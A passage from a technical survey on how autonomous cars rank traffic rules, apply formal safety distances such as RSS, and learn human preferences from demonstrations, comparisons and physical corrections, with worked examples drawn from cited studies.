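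Rules have to be fine-grained to be ranked sensibly. In a construction zone, for example, neither "avoid hazards" nor "stay out of closed lanes" should always come first. An empty closed lane may be the best place for the car to go if a lorry is sliding towards it, but the car should stay where it is if the hazard is a sheet of cardboard. Whoever writes the rules therefore has to divide hazards by severity, so that avoiding a likely serious collision ranks above staying out of a closed lane, and avoiding cardboard ranks below it.

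*The Reasonable Crowd* (Helou, Dusi and colleagues, 2021) is the main test of whether a rulebook matches people's judgment. The researchers, mostly from nuTonomy's successor Motional, collected 92 traffic scenarios, each with several ways of driving through it, and asked people which of two ways they preferred. They scored every drive on 14 rules written by experts, then compared statistical models trained on the preferences with a rulebook that engineers had put together without seeing them.

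Models using only the 14 rules predicted the preferences with high accuracy. The rulebook was less accurate than the best of the trained models, but Helou and colleagues judged the loss acceptable because anyone can read the rulebook and see why it ranks one drive above another. The answers also pointed to mistakes in the ranking and to possible new rules. This is fairly good evidence that a short ranked list can capture what onlookers think of ordinary driving in a limited setting. It is weaker evidence about rare conflicts like the one with the school bus, and what people prefer to watch isn't always what the law requires.

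*Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021), by Wei Xiao and colleagues, describes a planner built on this idea. The planner first searches for a trajectory that satisfies every rule. If none exists, it relaxes the least important group of rules and tries again, moving up to more important groups until it finds a trajectory.

Sushant Veer and colleagues (2023), in *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles*, turned the ranking back into a reward function so that standard optimisation software could handle it. They gave each rule more weight than all the rules below it combined. With three rules, the weights could be 4, 2 and 1. Going past the bus then carries a penalty of 4, while staying carries a penalty of at most 2 + 1 = 3, even if the car blocks someone and makes no progress. Their planner produced new plans about seven to ten times a second.

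This works because each rule is either kept or broken, with a small extra term to separate trajectories that keep and break the same rules. If penalties can grow without limit, as the waiting penalty did, no fixed set of weights reproduces the ranking. The weights also grow quickly. With 14 rules and weights that double from each rule to the next, the top rule counts 8,192 times as much as the bottom one.

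### Formal limits on motion

Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua (2017), of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, took a different route in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. Their proposal, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), puts limits on how a car may move and lets its planner pursue any objective within them. Their best-known limit is the minimum distance to the car in front:

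d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max),

or zero if this comes out negative. Here v_r is the speed of the rear car, v_f the speed of the front car, and ρ the rear car's response time. The formula assumes the worst. The front car brakes as hard as it can, at b_max, while the rear car accelerates at a for the whole response time and then brakes at only b_min. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it starts to brake and the third is its braking distance. The last term subtracts the front car's braking distance.

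Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a response time of half a second, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². The distance is 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres, which is a gap of two seconds. The formula is exact, but its result depends on numbers that someone has to choose. If the rear car commits to braking at 6 m/s² instead of 4, the distance drops to 22 metres. The shorter gap is more practical in dense traffic, where other drivers will cut into a longer one, but the harder braking is rougher on passengers and the driver behind.

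When the gap gets too small, the car has to brake until the distance is safe again. RSS has similar limits for side-by-side driving and for places where a pedestrian might be hidden from view. It also holds that right of way is given and not taken, so a car with priority must still brake for one that fails to yield. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that no collisions would occur if every road user followed the rules and the assumptions about braking and response times held.

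Philip Koopman, Beth Osyk and Jack Weast (2019) examined those assumptions in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*. Slopes, bends and slippery patches change how hard a car can brake, sometimes in the middle of braking. Allowing for the worst case makes the required gaps much longer, and in some situations no gap guarantees safety. They also corrected the formula to account for collisions partway through braking. For example, a car travelling at 20 m/s that brakes at 8 m/s² needs 25 metres to stop, and so does a car ahead of it travelling at 10 m/s that can brake at only 2 m/s² on ice. With no response time, the original formula therefore gives a minimum distance of zero, although the rear car would hit the front one almost at once.

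Safety rules can also keep a car from reaching its goal. A car that has to pull over in an emergency might keep braking to stay a safe distance from other cars and miss the hard shoulder. In *Goal-Aware RSS for Complex Scenarios via Program Logic*, Ichiro Hasuo, Clovis Eberhart and colleagues (2022) extended the rules to guarantee that the car also reaches its goal. In their experiments, the extended rules kept the car safe and got it to its goal.

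Mobileye builds RSS into its own driving systems. RSS also influenced IEEE 2846, a 2022 industry standard. The standard lists assumptions about other road users that developers of safety models should consider, such as how hard the car in front might brake, but it doesn't set values for these assumptions.

RSS wouldn't have kept Waymo's cars behind the school buses. A car that creeps past a bus at 5 mph may keep every distance the model requires, and the precautions for hidden pedestrians would only limit its speed. Engineers who want the car to stay stopped for a school bus have to add that rule separately.

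### What a ranking can't repair

A ranking can only compare the outcomes it is given, and these may be wrong. On the morning of 12 January 2026, two months after the fix, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus picking up children. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, the car sent a prompt to Waymo's remote staff asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. An employee in Michigan answered "No", and the car passed the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, one right behind the Waymo.

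Once the software treats the signals as off, going no longer counts as breaking the bus rule. In the illustrative example, the penalty for going falls from 5 to 0, so the car passes the bus whether the software sums penalties or ranks rules, even if the priorities are perfect.

Uncertainty causes a different problem for strict rankings. Suppose a car is 99% sure that a parked bus has its signals off. If the car adds up the penalties, going has an expected penalty of 0.01 × 5 = 0.05 and staying has a penalty of 3 for lost progress, so it drives on. Under a strict ranking, 0.05 on the top rule outweighs any delay, so the car would get stuck behind every parked bus. The designer has to set a cutoff, say a 2% chance that the signals are on, below which the car treats them as off. Choosing that cutoff means trading a child's safety against other people's time, which ranking the rules was supposed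 to avoid.

A cutoff would at least let the car treat a remote answer as evidence rather than fact. Suppose the signals are equally likely to be on or off, and remote staff give the wrong answer 5% of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals are on is 5%, which is above the cutoff, so the car should wait and ask someone else. A second independent "No" would lower the chance to about 0.3%. Asking again takes a few seconds, and it helps only if the second person isn't misled by the same thing as the first, such as a poor camera angle.

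Wrong predictions can do as much harm as wrong perception, though a ranking offers some protection when the mistake concerns a less important rule. For example, the false belief that a waiting car was in the bus's way no longer matters once the bus rule ranks first. But a ranking makes a mistake about the top rule worse. A car that wrongly predicted that someone was about to run into its path would brake hard no matter how close the car behind it was, unless the rulebook ranked the danger of a rear collision equally high.

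Rules that nobody listed are even harder to handle. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions*, Hogan recalls meeting a rolling roadblock after moving to California. Hogan had never heard of one, but slowed down and stayed behind the patrol car, reasonably guessing that an officer swerving with flashing lights did not want to be passed. A planner without a rule for roadblocks might detect only a slow vehicle and an open shoulder.

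Engineers can write a rule for rolling roadblocks now that they have seen the problem. They can also add a broader rule, such as having the car slow down and follow whenever emergency lights appear in a situation it can't classify. That would cover many cases nobody has thought of, but it would sometimes make the car slow down on a freeway for no good reason.

### Taking orders from people in the road

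An officer's hand signal is a rule that takes effect mid-drive. It seems to belong above traffic lights, signs and lane markings, since the officer is there to override them, and below the rule against hitting people. If an officer waves a car through a red light and a pedestrian steps out, the car should stop. Robots that take spoken or written instructions need a similar ranking of the principles their designers give them.

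How long an order lasts is less clear. Rivers describes the fault behind Waymo's hand-signal recall as a failure to stay stopped. If a planner applies an order only while its cameras can see the officer, any lorry that drives between them cancels it. The software should store the order, but then it needs a rule for when to discard it. An officer who has finished may walk away without waving the car on, and a car that waits for permission to move would then block the junction. Human drivers check whether other traffic has started moving again.

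The car also has to decide whom to obey. Hogan asks what happens if the person who waves a car through a red light isn't a police officer. Obeying only people in uniform would be too narrow, because road workers direct traffic too, and the first person to hold back cars after a crash is often a passer-by. One answer is for the car to stop for almost anyone who signals it to, since a needless stop usually delays it by a few seconds, but to drive through a red light only for someone it recognises as having the authority to permit it. Pranksters could still hold the car up, and a passenger who felt threatened by the person in the road would want the car to leave.

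Orders can also conflict with one another. Hogan gives the example of police redirecting traffic along a route that leads onto a highway where the robotaxi isn't allowed. This has been possible in California since the state barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. The officer knows about the blocked road, and the state based its ban on what the cars have done in construction zones, but neither issued their order with the other's in mind. The car could stop and ask its remote staff, but it would then be stopped in the road the officer is trying to clear.

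## Learning what people want from demonstrations and comparisons

Traffic rules and officers' signals leave many driving decisions open. A car may merge into a tight gap or wait for a wide one, and both can be legal and safe. Which is better depends partly on the passenger. A passenger who prefers wide gaps would struggle to express that preference as a numerical weight, but shows it whenever they choose a wide gap. A robot can learn from such choices if it has a model of how people's choices depend on what they value.

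### What one choice reveals

Most of these methods assume noisily rational choice. When a person chooses between A and B, the probability that they pick A is

P(A) = exp(βR(A)) / (exp(βR(A)) + exp(βR(B))),

where R is the person's reward function and β measures how reliably they pick the option they value more. If A is better by 1 point and β = 1, the formula gives e/(e + 1), so the person picks A 73% of the time. At β = 3 they pick it 95% of the time, and at β = 0 they choose at random. Doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β, so researchers usually put a limit on the size of the weights.

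To learn from a choice, the robot applies the formula in reverse. Suppose it thinks a passenger is equally likely to be cautious or hurried. A cautious passenger values the wide gap 1 point more than the tight one, and a hurried passenger values it 1 point less. With β = 1, cautious passengers pick the wide gap 73% of the time and hurried ones 27%. If the passenger picks the wide gap, the probability that they are cautious rises to 0.73/(0.73 + 0.27), or 73%. If they pick it again, it rises to 0.73²/(0.73² + 0.27²), or 88%.

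A robot that assumed β = 3 would reach 95% after the first choice, which would be far too high if the passenger had barely looked at the options.

### Inverse reinforcement learning, step by step

Someone who demonstrates a task chooses one trajectory from all those they could have followed. Inverse reinforcement learning treats the demonstration as that kind of choice. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, use a version based on probabilities, which works roughly like this:

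1. The designer picks the features.
2. A person demonstrates the task, and the software adds up each feature along the trajectory.
3. For each candidate set of weights, the software works out how likely a noisily rational person with those weights would be to give this demonstration. This is exp(βR) for the demonstration, divided by the sum of exp(βR) over every trajectory the person could have followed.
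4. It updates the probability of each set of weights in the same way as for the cautious and hurried passengers.
5. The robot plans with the average of the weights, or with the most probable ones.

Here is the third step for a driver with three options and β = 1.

| Option | Reward if cautious | Reward if hurried | Chance if cautious | Chance if hurried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tight gap | 0 | 2 | 9% | 67% |
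| Wide gap | 1 | 1 | 24% | 24% |
| Wait for an empty lane | 2 | 0 | 67% | 9% |

If the driver waits, the probability that they are cautious rises from 50% to 88%. If they take the wide gap, it stays at 50%. The same action raised it to 73% when the only alternative was the tight gap, because the evidence an action provides about a person depends on their other options.

In a real task, the sum in the third step covers an enormous number of trajectories. Palan and colleagues leave the sum out, which amounts to assuming that it is about the same for every set of weights.

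### Options the person never had

A robot can easily be wrong about what else the person could have done. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet because they didn't notice the cheaper ones. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging and paying more.

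The same mistake can reverse what a robot learns about a driver. Suppose a lorry hides an empty stretch of lane from a cautious driver. She sees a tight gap and a wide one and takes the wide one, which should raise the robot's estimate that she is cautious to 73%. But the robot can see past the lorry, and its safety check has already ruled out the tight gap. It therefore assumes that she chose the wide gap over the empty stretch, and concludes with 73% probability that she is hurried.

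Freedman and colleagues measured the cost of such mistakes in simulation. A simulated person demonstrated the best route they knew across a grid with patches of lava, and a robot inferred the reward function while assuming a different set of routes. The researchers then compared its reward with that of a robot that knew the right set. They tested 24 cases of each kind of mistake, and the median loss was zero for every kind. The averages differed much more:

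| The mistake | Average loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| The person had the best route, and each side had routes the other lacked | about 0 | 1.2 |
| The person lacked the best route, and the robot's set included all of theirs | 0.23 | 1.6 |
| The person lacked the best route, and each side had routes the other lacked | 2.06 | 24.7 |

Reaching the goal earned 2 points, so the largest loss was about twelve times the value of finishing the task. The last row describes the driver behind the lorry. In such cases the person can choose the worst option in the robot's set, which leads the robot to infer the opposite of the truth.

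Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should err on the side of assuming too many options. This would help with the driver, since a robot that considered all three options would stay at 50%, which is uninformative but not misleading. But no people took part in the study, and the researchers mostly picked the sets of routes at random. It is unknown how often real demonstrations lead to the worst case.

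### People who demonstrate in order to teach

People may also behave differently when they know that a robot is learning from them. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, give the example of a robot learning whether it may walk on the grass. If both grass and pavement are allowed, someone who is just going somewhere might take either, but someone teaching the robot would deliberately cross the grass to show that it is allowed.

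Suppose the robot starts with a 50% probability that the grass is off limits, and the person takes the pavement. If the robot assumes the person is just walking, that probability rises to 67%. If it assumes the person is teaching, the probability rises to 100%, because a teacher would have used the grass if it were allowed. But if the grass is allowed and the person is just walking and chooses between the two at random, a robot that assumes teaching will wrongly become certain half the time that the grass is off limits.

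Milli and Dragan proved that, on any task, a robot that mistakes a teacher for someone just doing the task does at least as well as a robot that makes the opposite mistake. Their argument compares a robot that takes behaviour at face value with one that interprets it as teaching. When a person is just doing the task, the first robot does as well as any robot could, so the second can't beat it. By definition, a person who teaches does at least as well with the first robot as a person who doesn't. The first robot with a teacher therefore does at least as well as the second with a non-teacher.

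They then tested the robots on routes from 60 people in an earlier experiment by Mark Ho and colleagues. Participants moved across coloured tiles towards a goal worth 10 points, and lost 2 points for each step on some colours. One group earned money only for their own score. The other group knew that a learner would study their route, and also earned money for the learner's score. These teachers tended to visit several safe colours and loop over them.

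As the proof predicts, the face-value robot with teachers was significantly more accurate about which colours were safe than the lesson-seeking robot with non-teachers. The face-value robot also did slightly better when people really were teaching, though that difference was not statistically significant. One reason is that 30% of the teachers behaved less like the model of teaching than like people just doing the task. When Milli and Dragan simulated that mixture, the lesson-seeking robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90%, while the face-value robot's hardly changed.

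This can't be the whole explanation, because even at 90% the lesson-seeking robot would still have been ahead. Real teachers must differ from the model in other ways. Giving the robot a model that predicted the demonstrations better didn't improve its guesses about the reward. Milli and Dragan show that improving a model's predictions of what people do can worsen the inferences drawn from it about what they want.

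### Asking people to compare

Some people can't demonstrate what they want. A robot arm has more joints than a joystick has directions, and Stanford AI Lab describes a user with long experience of controlling robots who still moved the arm jerkily and stopped short of the target. Passengers may also want a car to drive differently from the way they drive themselves. Comparisons avoid both problems because the person only has to watch two trajectories and pick the better one. The robot also has an exact record of the two options, although the person may not have noticed the difference that matters.

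But each answer gives at most one bit of information, so the robot has to choose its questions well. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) presents a method for this called volume removal. The robot keeps a large sample of weights that fit the answers so far. It then searches for two trajectories that divide the sample as evenly as possible, so that either answer will eliminate a large share of it. The paper also proves that with three times as many questions as the best possible strategy, the method removes at least 95% as much volume, provided that the search always finds the best question and the sample is accurate.

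An even split doesn't guarantee a useful question, as the cautious and hurried passengers show. The robot again starts at even odds, and the rewards come from the table of driving options.

| Question | Expected answers overall | Expected answers for one type of passenger | Information gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tight gap or wide gap? | 50/50 | 73/27 | 0.16 bits |
| Tight gap or waiting? | 50/50 | 88/12 | 0.47 bits |
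| Wide gap or the same wide gap? | 50/50 | 50/50 | 0 bits |

Volume removal rates these three questions as equally good, so it can produce questions that compare a trajectory with itself, as Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020) point out in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*. They instead maximise the information gained, by looking for questions that the person can answer easily but whose answer the robot can't predict.

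An informative question can still give the user a choice between two absurd options. In *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, Katz, Maleki and colleagues give an example where the user must choose between a car that repeatedly crashes into another and a car that leaves the road and drives backwards. The answer would help determine the weights on collisions and lane keeping, but would reveal little about how anyone wants to travel. Katz and colleagues prefer instead to pick two likely but different sets of weights and show the user the best trajectory for each.

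### Ten questions about driving

Sadigh and colleagues tested volume removal on a simulated car, using the same five features as in their earlier model of how drivers respond. They first used a simulated user whose true weights they knew, and after 200 questions the estimated weights were close to the true ones. Volume removal also estimated the weights significantly better than random questions or questions from a ready-made list did.

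They then asked real people ten questions each, starting from a common estimate of the weights. Afterwards, the participants rated driving based on their own learned weights higher than driving based on slightly altered or very different ones. But in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, Sadigh (2017) acknowledges that most participants ended up with very similar weights, so the study doesn't show that the method can tailor a car to its passenger. She attributes the similarity to the features and the simulator. The common starting point probably contributed too, since ten answers can change an estimate only by a limited amount.

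Katz and colleagues found evidence that the features were too limited. They asked 15 licensed drivers 100 questions each and trained a small neural network to learn one feature in addition to four hand-written ones. On 75 further questions, the extra feature improved predictions for 14 of the 15 drivers, by between 2% and 21%. The exception was the driver whose answers the hand-written features already predicted best.

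### When a weighted sum is the wrong shape

The weighted sum is another limitation. If speed has a positive weight, faster is always better, so the formula can't express a preference for moderate speed unless the designer adds a feature for it. Bıyık and colleagues replaced the sum with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that doesn't fix the shape of the reward function in advance. It assumes that similar trajectories earn similar rewards, and it measures the uncertainty of each estimate.

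They tested it with a robot arm that played a kind of mini-golf. Ten people each gave different scores to eight targets, without telling the robot the scores or where the targets were. The robot could vary only the speed and angle of its shot. With a weighted sum of those two features, the best shot is always at an extreme, so the robot could not learn to aim for a target in the middle. Each person answered 15 questions for each of three methods, and five more to test the predictions.

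| Reward model | Questions | Correct predictions | Rating of the final shot (1–9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | chosen for information | 74% | 6.9 |
| Gaussian process | random | 62% | 5.1 |
| Weighted sum | chosen for information | 62% | 3.4 |

The first method was significantly better than the other two on both measures. The ratings also suggest that well-chosen questions have limited use when the reward function can't express what the person wants. However, Bıyık and colleagues chose a game in which a weighted sum was bound to do poorly. A Gaussian process also becomes slow with many features, so someone still has to choose a few good ones.

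### One demonstration, then comparisons

Demonstrations are rich in information but sloppy, while comparisons are more accurate but reveal little at a time. Palan and colleagues combined them in DemPref, which uses a demonstration to narrow down the plausible weights and then comparisons to refine them. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) includes a theorem that this is the most efficient order. This order makes sense because a robot can adapt its questions to what it has already learned but can't adapt a demonstration.

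In simulated driving, one demonstration and 10 comparisons gave as good an estimate as 30 comparisons alone. It took 35 comparisons alone to match that combination in the Lunar Lander game, and 20 in a task where a robot arm reached for a target. But in the reaching task, three demonstrations gave worse results than one, because they were of poor quality and made the robot more confident in the wrong weights.

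Fifteen people then trained a real arm to reach a target while staying low and avoiding a block. Each used two methods, one with five demonstrations and the other with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. They judged that the second method produced the better robot and preferred to use it again (p = 0.02 for both). With demonstrations alone, the arm often didn't try to reach the target. It had learned to put too much weight on avoiding the block, which was closer to the arm in one of the test set-ups than in training.

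Participants didn't find the combined method easier, however. The software took about 45 seconds to generate each question, which added up to 11 minutes of waiting. One person also found it hard to tell what the two trajectories were meant to show. If a user can't see the relevant difference, their answer is close to random, and a robot that assumes a high β will treat it as stronger evidence than it is.

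### Preferences that shift with traffic

All these methods assume that a person's reward function stays the same from one question to the next. But a passenger who likes wide gaps may want a tight one after someone cuts in. If they choose each once, the robot in the earlier example goes back to 50%, where it started.

In *Active Learning of Reward Dynamics from Hierarchical Queries*, Basu, Bıyık and colleagues modelled each user as having two reward functions, one for each mood, and a rule for switching between them. For each question, the user watches a scene, picks one of two ways for it to continue, then picks again from where the first choice led. The robot can therefore learn how another driver's behaviour in one part of the question affects the user's choice in the next. In simulations, the method recovered both reward functions but needed hundreds of questions.

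The results with ten real people were much less clear. Each person's two reward functions were nearly the same, with average rewards that differed by only 6% to 12%. People gave high ratings to driving based on either one, and the researchers found no significant link between mood and preference. They suggest that legal driving leaves little room for variation and that their simulator may not have made anyone angry. On this evidence, a robot that ignored mood would lose little, but if the simulator didn't make anyone angry, the study couldn't measure how people's preferences change in a traffic jam.

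### Comparing one quality at a time

A single choice also doesn't show why the person made it. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that has to move toast onto a plate with a spatula. In one attempt it picks up the toast with its gripper, which is unhygienic. In another it uses the spatula but drops the toast. People disagree about which attempt is better overall, but they can easily say which is cleaner and which is more careful.

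In one method, people name the qualities they want to judge in their own words and pick the better attempt on each. A reward model takes a video and the name of a quality and produces a score. Because the model can process language, it can treat "speed" and "fast" as nearly the same quality. The researchers then train a policy on recorded attempts labelled with these scores, so it learns which behaviour goes with a high or low score on each quality. To get good behaviour, they set the target scores high.

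For the toast task, people compared 295 pairs of attempts and gave 1,477 judgments, about five per pair, under 41 different names. Each judgment took roughly half as long as an overall comparison, since people could make several from one viewing. Across four real tasks, including folding shorts and laying a table, the method beat the next best by an average of 38 percentage points. Its lead over ordinary comparisons was less consistent in simulation. In sorting objects into containers, it succeeded 84% of the time, against 79% for the same number of overall judgments, a difference within the margin of error.

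Keeping the qualities separate also let the robot combine them in new ways. In one simulation, the training data showed it placing a nut quickly on the left peg and slowly on the right peg. It learned to place the nut quickly on the right peg.

But someone still has to choose the target scores. When a robot can't be both fast and careful, separate judgments of speed and care don't determine how much of one to give up for the other. The method also depends on which qualities people think to mention. Torne and colleagues note that a robot laying a table shouldn't point a knife at anyone nearby, but the robot will learn this only if the people judging it notice the knife.

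### Human ratings of driving models

Developers of driving models have started to use human judgments too. The usual test compares a model's planned trajectory with what a human driver did in the same recorded scene. This can penalise a model for passing an obstacle on the left when the driver passed it on the right, even if both were fine. *WOD-E2E*, Waymo's 2025 dataset of 4,021 rare and difficult driving scenes, instead includes people's ratings of several possible trajectories for each test scene. A model scores well if its trajectory is close to a highly rated one.

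In *Poutine*, Luke Rowe and colleagues (2025) used such ratings for training as well. They refined a driving model by reinforcement learning on fewer than 500 rated scenes, and the model won Waymo's 2025 competition on the dataset.

The ratings have some of the same weaknesses as the methods above. The raters are onlookers, so they don't feel the braking as a passenger would. Because the scenes are recordings, nobody reacts to the model's trajectory. If that trajectory cuts in front of another car, the raters have to imagine how hard the other driver would have braked.

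## Learning from a person's pushes and corrections

People usually give demonstrations and comparisons before a robot starts work, but they often notice what they want only when they see the robot doing something else. If a robot arm carries a mug so high above a table that a drop would break it, a person can push the arm down. Under impedance control, the usual method for arms that work near people, the arm behaves as if a spring joined it to its planned path. It gives way to the push and then returns to the path, so the person has to keep pushing until the task is over.

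In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (2017), Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues argued that a robot should treat a person's push as evidence about its objective. The robot plans the best trajectory under that objective, so if a person pushes to change the trajectory, the objective is probably wrong.

### From a push to new weights

When somebody pushes the arm, the robot goes through four steps:

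1. It bends its planned trajectory in the direction of the push, keeping the start and end in place. The result is its guess at what the person wanted.
2. It adds up each feature along the planned trajectory and along the bent one.
3. It changes its weights in proportion to the difference.
4. It plans again with the new weights and carries on with the task.

The rule for the third step is

w_new = w_old + α × (f(τ_H) − f(τ_R)),

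where τ_R is the robot's planned trajectory, τ_H is the bent one, f is the list of feature totals and α is the step size. If a feature is higher on the bent trajectory, its weight goes up.

The rule follows from assuming that people are noisily rational, meaning that they tend to pick corrections that lead to a good trajectory without too much effort. After an approximation, the logarithm of the probability of a correction is w·(f(τ_H) − f(τ_R)), minus a penalty for effort that doesn't depend on w. To reflect some confidence in the old weights, the robot also subtracts ‖w − w_old‖²/(2α). Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives f(τ_H) − f(τ_R) = (w − w_old)/α, which is the rule above. A larger α therefore means less confidence in the old weights.

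Suppose α is 1, and the robot has two features, distance from a laptop and height above the table, with both weights at 0. A person pushes the cup away from the laptop, which increases the distance by 0.3 and accidentally increases the height by 0.1. The robot raises its weight on distance to 0.3 and its weight on height to 0.1. For the rest of the task, it will keep the cup away from the laptop, as the person wanted, but it will also tend to carry the cup higher.

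The result is worse if the robot's features don't include distance from the laptop. The only change it can measure is then the accidental one in height, so it learns only to lift the cup, and it would have done better to ignore the push.

### Does it save people effort?

Bajcsy and colleagues tested the method on a seven-joint arm with ten people, all of whom had technical backgrounds. In each of three tasks, the arm carried a cup for 15 seconds and made one mistake: it tilted the cup, carried it too high or passed over a laptop. Each person did every task twice with a robot that learned from pushes and twice with one that used only impedance control.

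People pushed the learning robot significantly less hard and for less time, and its cup followed a path closer to the right one (p < 0.0001 for all three). They rated its understanding of what they wanted at 5.1 on a seven-point scale, against 1.7 for the other robot. But they didn't find the learning robot more predictable. One participant said that after a hard push it sometimes seemed to "fall into another mode".

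The other robot couldn't learn at all, so almost any sensible learning rule would probably have beaten it. The test was also easy because each task had only one wrong weight. The researchers chose the right behaviour and showed it to the participants beforehand, so the study shows that people can convey a known objective by pushing. People who are still deciding what they want might push less consistently.

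A robot could also follow the bent trajectory without learning any weights. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) compared the two approaches in a simulation where a person wanted a cup kept away from a laptop. The learning robot needed fewer corrections, because each correction changed its plan for the whole task. Once a robot has learned to stay close to one table, it will also stay close to the next without the second push that a robot that only bends its path would need.

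### Changing one feature at a time

A robot arm with seven joints is awkward to push. Someone who wants to lower the cup may also tilt it, then have to push again to undo what the robot learned from the tilt. In work first published in 2018, Losey and colleagues address this by assuming that each push is meant to correct one feature. The robot finds the feature that changed most and updates only its weight. In the cup example, it raises the weight on distance by 0.3 and leaves the weight on height unchanged.

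The researchers tested this with a simulated person who tended to accidentally pull the cup towards their own body. That person had to correct the robot in an average of 5.24 time steps when it updated every weight, and 3.56 when it updated only one. With a simulated person who pushed perfectly, the two methods gave the same result.

Twelve people then used both methods on a real arm. In one task the robot carried a cup too high, and in the other it also held the cup at the wrong angle. When both weights were wrong, updating them one at a time led to significantly better final weights. When only the height weight was wrong, updating one at a time kept the cup's angle closer to correct but led to a significantly worse height. The height may have been worse because some pushes tilted the cup more than they lowered it, so the robot left the height weight unchanged.

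Participants felt they had less to undo with the one-at-a-time robot, and its weights moved in the wrong direction less often in both tasks. But participants didn't spend significantly less time or force correcting it. They knew which method the robot was using, so they may have adapted how they pushed.

The method can't help when the robot's model lacks the feature the person meant to correct. If the model includes only height, then height is the feature that changed most, and the robot still learns from the accidental change in height.

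### Does any known feature explain the push?

In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018), the robot checks whether a push makes sense before learning from it. A person who wants to raise the cup will push it roughly straight up. If they push mostly sideways and the cup rises a little, they probably wanted something else.

The robot first computes u*, the smallest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount. It then compares this with the actual push u:

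β = k / (2(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)),

where k is the number of directions in which a person can push, and β is the reliability number from noisily rational choice. A high β means that the person got this change in the features with little wasted effort.

Suppose a robot knows only about height, and a person pushes it 3 units sideways and 1 unit up. The push is in a plane, so k is 2. The smallest push with the same effect on height is 1 unit up, so β = 2/(2 × (10 − 1)), or about 0.11. If the person had pushed only 0.3 units sideways and 1 unit up, β would be 2/(2 × (1.09 − 1)), or about 11.

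The robot uses β to estimate the probability that the push concerned something its objective already includes. The estimate is based on recorded pushes for which the researchers knew whether this was true. The lower the probability, the less the robot learns from the push. At 10%, the robot in the cup example raises the weight on height by roughly 0.01 instead of 0.1.

To collect the recordings, the researchers asked 12 people to correct a particular feature while the arm followed a fixed path. They then calculated β for different sets of features that the robot's model could include. β was significantly higher when the set included the feature the person had meant to correct (p = 0.0017).

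In four tasks, twelve people also corrected a robot as it learned. In two of the tasks, the robot had no feature for what people were asked to correct, and the cautious robot ended up significantly closer to the desired behaviour than one that learned from every push (p = 0.001). In the other two, the robots did about equally well, so the caution seems to have done little harm.

Participants noticed less unintended learning with the cautious robot, but they didn't rate it significantly better at completing the task. This is to be expected, because the robot had only avoided learning something false and still couldn't account for the missing feature.

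A low β can also mean that the person is clumsy. In the recordings, β was close to zero for pushes about unknown features but varied widely for pushes about known ones. The robot may therefore learn least from people who find the arm hardest to move, and they would have to push more often.

### Teaching the robot a new feature

A robot that cannot explain a person's push can ask what it is missing. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), the robot asks the person for "feature traces" when β is below a set threshold. To teach the robot about the laptop, the person places its arm above the laptop and guides it away until the distance feels comfortable, then repeats this from other starting points.

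The robot assumes that the missing feature, closeness to the laptop, falls steadily along each trace from about 1 to about 0. Every pair of points on a trace therefore gives a comparison, with the earlier point scoring higher. A trace of 20 points gives 190 comparisons, so a few traces can train a small neural network to compute the feature. The network also learns to give all the traces similar starting values and similar ending values.

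The robot adds the new feature with a weight of 0, then updates that weight using the push that it couldn't explain. If that push reduced closeness by 0.3, the weight becomes −0.3, and the robot keeps the cup away from the laptop.

Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues first had an expert teach a real robot arm six features, using 20 or 40 recorded traces for each. The features ranged from simple ones, such as height above the table, to harder ones, such as keeping farther from a person's front than from their side. The researchers then ran a user study in a simulator. They report that their method needed much less human input than learning the whole reward from demonstrations, and that the learned rewards worked better in new situations. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extended the approach so that a person can teach a robot all its features one by one before teaching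 it how to combine them.

Teaching a feature takes more thought than pushing the robot. The person has to know what the robot is missing and cover enough of the space around it. This is fairly easy for distance from an object but harder for something like slowing down near objects. The person also has to interrupt the task and start each trace in a place the robot should avoid, such as above a laptop when the robot is holding a cup of coffee.

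### Naming the feature in doubt

People can accidentally leave a feature out of their teaching. Someone showing a robot how to carry coffee may concentrate on keeping the cup upright and pass a laptop at varying distances. The robot can't tell whether they don't care about the laptop or weren't paying attention to it.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, use this variation to infer which features a person was attending to. If ten demonstrations all keep the cup within 3 degrees of upright but pass the laptop at distances from 5 to 40 centimetres, the person was probably attending to the angle and not to the distance. The robot compares the variation in each feature with what simulated demonstrators produce when they attend to that feature and when they ignore it. A language model removes features that are unlikely to matter for the task. The robot then tells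 the person what it is uncertain about, such as how to handle distance to the laptop, and asks for more demonstrations by hand.

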